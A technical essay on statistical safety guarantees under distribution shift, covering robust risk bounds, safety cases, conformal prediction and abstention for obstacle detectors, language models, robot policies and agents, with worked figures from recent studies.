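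They also measure stability when only the distribution of a chosen variable can change, which can give a very different answer. The earlier detector misses 0.05% of obstacles by day and 2% at night, and 1% of test encounters are at night. If its overall miss rate may not exceed 0.5%, the largest tolerable Kullback-Leibler radius against every possible shift is 0.0056. If only the share of night encounters can change, the limit holds until that share reaches 23%, a divergence of 0.53, which is almost a hundred times as large.

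The argument still needs evidence that real shifts are smaller than the tolerable radius, and with generic balls they are often larger. A rise in the share of night driving from 1% to 2.5% uses up a total variation radius of 1.5%. The rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set implied a chi-squared divergence of at least 0.05, more than twice the 0.023 allowed here. Asking the reverse question lets engineers find this out before deployment, without guessing a radius.

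### What a safety case has to state

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If it relies on a robust guarantee, it has to say which distance it uses, what lies at the centre of the ball and how large the radius is. It also needs evidence for the radius, a way to monitor the shift and conditions under which the guarantee expires. For the detector with a 0.5% limit, with 0.05% and 2% as upper confidence bounds on its failure rates, these entries could be:

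| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Distance | Share of encounters at night, plus total variation for all other changes within day and within night |
| Centre | Test results for one version of the detector, with its cameras, cities and dates |
| Radius | At most 15% of encounters at night, and at most 0.15% for other changes |
| Evidence | Night shares in nineteen comparable cities, none above 15% |
| Monitoring | Weekly night share from vehicle logs, and a sample of encounters checked by people |
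| Expiry | A night share above 15%, a new camera, a retrained detector, or twelve months |

With 15% of encounters at night, the failure rate is at most 0.34%, which leaves just over 0.15% for everything else. The evidence in the table supports only the 15% figure. It does not show that new road layouts, dirty lenses and unfamiliar vehicles together stay within 0.15%, so a reviewer should reject the case or demand a more reliable detector. If the table gave only one radius, the reviewer could easily miss this gap.

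To monitor these other changes, people or a second sensor would have to check about 600 independent encounters and find no failures to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate in the new conditions is below 0.5%. The same checks would also support the contract in these conditions directly, without a radius. The radius therefore matters most early in a deployment, before engineers have checked that many encounters.

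## Do these guarantees mean anything for foundation models with open-ended inputs?

A safety case like the one for the obstacle detector is much harder to write for a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Examples are the language models behind chatbots and the vision-language-action models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. People can type anything into a chatbot, so it is unclear what centre, distance and radius an ambiguity set should have.

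### The case against

Every guarantee in this field assumes a stable nominal distribution from which calibration cases are drawn independently. Prompts to a chatbot change with the news, the school year and the new products companies build on it, so a sample collected in March represents only March's prompts. Within a conversation, later prompts depend on earlier answers, so a thousand prompts from fifty conversations are closer to fifty independent cases than to a thousand.

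A Wasserstein guarantee also assumes a distance under which nearby inputs carry similar risks. Counting changed words doesn't provide one for language, because adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning and a paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing every word. In a position paper on language-model agents, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) concede that nobody yet has an adequate metric for the meanings these models handle.

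Users who adapt to the system break the assumption that the deployment distribution doesn't depend on the component's weaknesses. Suppose one prompt in a million draws a dangerous answer. If somebody publishes such a prompt and copies of it make up 1% of traffic, the failure rate rises from 0.0001% to 1%. A total variation ball of radius 0.01 contains this shift, but a chi-squared ball needs a radius of about 50. Tests on ordinary prompts can't put an upper limit on how many people will copy the bad one. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, point out that engineers can't expect to sample from a truly adversarial distribution, because it wouldn't be adversarial if they could easily anticipate it.

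New uses can violate the overlap assumption. If nobody pasted tax forms into the chatbot during calibration, neither weights nor a chi-squared or Kullback-Leibler ball can account for them. The same problem arises with night images when a system was tested only on daytime ones.

Finally, all the guarantees assume that the deployed component is the one that engineers tested. A provider can replace the model behind an interface and so change the failure rate, even if every prompt stays the same. Zollo and colleagues' method works with models that engineers can reach only through such an interface, but only if nobody modifies the model without the engineers' knowledge.

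### A score turns text into a number

Most of these objections are weaker when the task is fixed and someone can score the outcome. Suppose a language model extracts the parties and dates from contracts, and the loss is the fraction it gets wrong. Each contract, however long, then yields one loss between 0 and 1, and measuring a shift in the distribution of these losses doesn't require a distance between texts. As with prediction sets, a bound on the f-divergence between the old and new documents also holds for their losses. If the total variation distance between the old and new loss distributions is at most ρ, the average loss rises by at most ρ.

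Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, derived such a bound for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives relevant documents or examples along with the question. They measure shift by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let R be the average loss on calibration data and σ its standard deviation. Apart from sampling error, the average loss within a radius ρ is at most

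$$R+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-R)+2\rho(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{2-\rho^2}\;\sigma .$$

For R = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, the formula gives 0.57 at a radius of 0.1 and 0.65 at a radius of 0.2. Because it is built from a mean and a variance, it can only limit the average loss, although the theorem as printed reads as if it limited the loss of each answer.

Kang and colleagues tested the bound with Llama-2-7b on four text-generation datasets. It held, and it remained informative up to a radius of about 0.2. The earlier shift from 1% to 40% night driving is 0.41 in the same units. The test shifts only reweighted existing examples, so they included no new kinds of request. The loss was one minus ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer, so an answer that matched the reference except for a missing "not" would score almost perfectly.

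Zollo and colleagues used statistical upper bounds on toxicity to choose a chatbot's system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's message. They required at least 92.5% of the chatbot's replies to score below 0.05 for toxicity, with 95% confidence. Of the 20 candidate prompts, the one with the most helpful replies failed this requirement, so they chose the most helpful prompt that was certified to meet it.

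They then moved from ordinary chat to red-team prompts, which people had written to provoke harmful replies. The data were 40,000 scored chat examples and 38,961 unscored red-team prompts. They estimated likelihood ratios with a classifier, then used rejection sampling to select scored examples that matched the red-team prompts. The resulting upper bound on median toxicity held, but at 0.0154 it was almost nineteen times the observed median of 0.00083. The uncorrected bound failed because, at 0.00078, it was slightly below the observed median. A bound on the median also doesn't limit how toxic the worse half of the replies can be, which is the half that matters for safety.

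### Weighting prompts by their meaning

The likelihood ratio between two collections of raw text is practically impossible to estimate. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and uses a classifier to weight the calibration cases, as in weighted conformal prediction. To stop one unusual prompt from making the prediction set infinite, it replaces the new prompt's weight with the largest calibration weight.

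Some inflation remains when only a few calibration prompts resemble the new ones. A 90% set always contains every answer if the effective sample size is below 9, but never has to if it is 81 or more.

The tests used 16 open models and multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects. Each test calibrated on one subject and tested on another, giving 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction and a target of 90%, every model had pairs with coverage well below the target, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short. The weights raised median coverage for every model but made the prediction sets modestly larger. They helped most where coverage was furthest below the target.

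Lin and colleagues also prove a lower bound on coverage, in which the possible loss of coverage depends on how much the one-dimensional score distributions differ, not directly on how different the prompts look. This supports the case for scored tasks. But measuring that difference requires correct answers from the new subject, so the bound doesn't certify 90% coverage in practice. The method also needs a batch of new prompts in advance, which rules out a use that nobody has tried yet.

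### How often a model must decline to answer

Open-ended answers rarely allow a useful prediction set, so much recent work lets the model abstain instead. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, asks when abstention can bring the average loss of the remaining answers down to a target α. Let μ be the average loss if the model answers everything, and p the share of inputs it answers. The answered inputs contribute at most αp to μ. The others contribute at most 1 − p, because no loss exceeds 1. Therefore

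$$\mu\le\alpha p+(1-p)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad 1-p\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

No confidence score, statistical bound or amount of calibration data can get around this limit. If the largest possible loss, M, is below 1, M replaces the 1 in the denominator and the required abstention rises. The table shows the limit for a target of 10%, with losses averaged over five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

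| Task | Average loss | Least possible abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in JSON fields | 3.3% | 0% |
| Multiple choice, humanities | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| Finding names in news text (CoNLL) | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Real search questions (NQ Open) | 80.4% | 78.2% |

These models are small by current standards, and the limit falls as models improve. For finding names in news text, it drops from 35.6% with a 3-billion-parameter model to 15.6% with a 72-billion-parameter model.

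Reaching the limit requires a confidence score that ranks the errors perfectly, and real scores don't do this. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with targets of up to 20%. The best of three statistical bounds certified 80 of them, or 11%, and all 80 met their target on test data from the same distribution. These results support the guarantees when the distribution doesn't shift, but also show that they are seldom available.

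### Fourteen violations in sixteen transfers

Kotte then calibrated on one dataset and deployed on another, such as news text and then social-media posts, or trivia and then search questions. With a fixed threshold and a target of 10%, the average loss on answered inputs exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Without abstention, the average loss on the new data was between 40% and 84%, so a valid method had to abstain on at least 33% to 82% of inputs, depending on the transfer.

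Adaptive conformal inference also failed in 14 of the 16, at all seven step sizes. One reason is that Kotte's version counts an abstention as a loss of zero. A model that answers a fifth of its inputs and gets half of those wrong then has an average loss of 10%, which looks like success. The printed update rule also makes the model answer more readily after an error and less readily after a correct answer, which is backwards. If the experiments used the rule as printed, they are weak evidence of how a correct version would perform. The failures of the fixed threshold don't depend on the update rule.

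A sequential monitor did better, with no violations of the target on the same 16 transfers. It belongs to a family of tests that work like a bet against the claim "the risk is at least α". The account starts at 1, and each outcome with loss r multiplies it by 1 + κ(α − r), where κ is the size of the bet. If the claim is true, the account is not expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Engineers can therefore check it after every outcome without weakening the test. With α = 10%, κ = 0.5 and δ = 10%, a correct answer multiplies the account by 1.05 and a completely wrong one by 0.55. Reaching 1/δ = 10 takes 48 correct answers if there are no errors, or 60 if there is one completely wrong answer.

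The monitor avoided violations on the difficult transfers by abstaining whenever it couldn't certify the risk. On other data, where the target was achievable, it answered 65–97% of inputs. However, it needs the correct outcome for every input, including those it didn't answer. Kotte proves that feedback on the given answers alone can't support such a guarantee under arbitrary shift. While abstaining, a system with only that feedback can't tell whether conditions have improved, so it must either abstain forever or start answering again without evidence.

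Full feedback is realistic when tests later check the program, or when clerks review the forms anyway. For medical questions, a doctor would have to answer every question too. Even with full feedback, the monitor can detect an abrupt change only from the outcomes that follow it, so it can't prevent the first errors.

### Certifying that the model answers enough

A certificate that limits only the risk is easy to satisfy by answering almost nothing. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, add a second requirement, that the system answer at least a share β of the new inputs. They study covariate shift with n labelled cases from the old distribution and m unlabelled inputs from the new one. A certificate is possible only if β lies below the largest share that the system could answer at the permitted risk. The necessary gap is roughly

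$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{m}}+\text{the cost of estimating the weights},$$

where κ here describes how sharply the risk changes near that largest share. Halving the first two terms takes four times as much data of both kinds.

The importance weights are the main obstacle. The study compares three statistical models of what engineers know about them. If engineers know only an upper limit on the likelihood ratio, no fixed amount of data is enough for every possible shift. A practical method has to divide the inputs into groups in advance and assume that only the sizes of the groups change.

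In 1,024 simulated settings, the method certified 583 with exact weights and 8 with estimated weights. None of these certificates was false. On a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, it certified nothing. Liu and colleagues rightly present this as an honest result, but with 8 certificates in 1,024 settings, an operator would almost always need another kind of evidence.

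### Abstention for a robot policy

Robot policies face a narrower set of inputs than chatbots, and simulators or force sensors can score the outcome. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) adds abstention to vision-language-action models that pick up groceries in simulation. At each decision, the policy proposes several actions (eight in the main test) by adding random noise to one action, and the robot executes the best. Sometimes all the candidates are unsafe, which here mainly means that the gripper would press much harder than in expert demonstrations. A small network predicts this danger from the camera images, the task and the proposed action, and the robot abstains if the prediction exceeds a calibrated threshold.

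Abstaining on 20% of decisions reduced unsafe actions from 8.6% to 3.1%, while task success rose from 68% to 71%. An ordinary threshold without a guarantee reduced unsafe actions to 3.4%, but that rate varied much more across random splits of the data, from 2.0% to 14.3%, compared with 1.8% to 6.1% for the method with the guarantee.

The target was at most 5% unsafe actions among those executed, and the results met it on 86% of splits. The proof doesn't quite support this target, because the calibration rule limits unsafe executions to 5% of all decisions, including abstentions. If the robot executes 78% of decisions, the rule allows up to 6.4% of executed actions to be unsafe.

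The bound still held on 78–81% of splits under moderate shifts, such as new objects or a different set of tasks. It failed when action noise, a software setting, was raised to 0.25, above the range of 0.02 to 0.20 that Singh and colleagues had used for calibration. At 0.25, the median rate of unsafe actions was 8.7% and the target held on only 34% of splits, yet the robot abstained less often than before. An easy remedy is to calibrate over a wider range of noise than the robot will use.

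Other changes require new calibration data. When the danger predictor was applied to another policy without retraining, the bound held on 42% of splits. It also held on 42% of splits for handling a ketchup bottle, a hard task left out of the training data. All the experiments were in simulation, so they don't show how much the results would differ with real grippers and objects.

### Contracts for agents

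An agent built on a language model makes plans and then acts through software tools or a robot, so one score at the end may come too late. Bensalem and colleagues propose three probabilistic contracts in sequence. Take a care robot that has to visit three rooms before 15:00. Before it moves, the first layer checks the plan against the instruction and the rules, such as rest hours. The next uses sensor data to check that conditions are within the robot's ODD. During movement, the last layer limits speed and force. If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

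$$\Pr(\text{safe})\ge p_1+p_2+p_3-2,$$

even if their failures are related. Three layers at 99.9% each give at least 99.7%.

To handle drift, Bensalem and colleagues want contracts that degrade gradually, so that violating the assumption by ε weakens the guarantee by at most an amount proportional to ε, much like the Lipschitz penalty Lε. This is the right form for a guarantee under shift, but it requires a metric for meaning, which is still missing. The steps of an agent's run also depend on each other, so the usual confidence bounds for the three probabilities don't apply. Engineers must also estimate these probabilities again after every model update. The proposal includes an illustrative calculation but no experiment, so it is a research plan, not a method operators could use now.

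### Narrow tools, robots and general assistants

The case for robust guarantees is good for a narrow tool. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for instance to route customer messages. The shifts included new topics, changed frequencies of the correct options and requests that no option fits. With a certified threshold, the error rate of the answers exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. The threshold's 90% confidence level would allow about three even without any shift. Conformal prediction sets exceeded the target in 9 to 14 tests. A simple test on the frequencies of the predicted options also detected 95–99% of the changes in how often each option was correct. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for shifts they haven't seen, but an operator of such a tool can fix the model version,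 check a sample of decisions every week and recalibrate.

A guarantee for a robot policy can be meaningful if it specifies the tasks, the hardware, the model version and settings such as action noise. The robot will still encounter unexpected scenes, so the radius needs the same evidence as it would for a car's detector. A robot's mistakes are harder to undo than a misrouted message, and abstaining is safe only if the robot can stop safely partway through a movement.

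The case against these guarantees is much stronger for a general assistant. No single score covers a poem, a tax question and a piece of code, and an average over all of them could hide a dangerous failure rate in one. An operator can certify separate tasks, such as translating product manuals, and the highest certified failure rate is then an upper bound for any mix of those tasks. But this doesn't cover the new uses that people buy a general assistant for, or users who search for its weaknesses. A single failure probability for everything the assistant might do would require a limit on future uses, which none of these methods provides.
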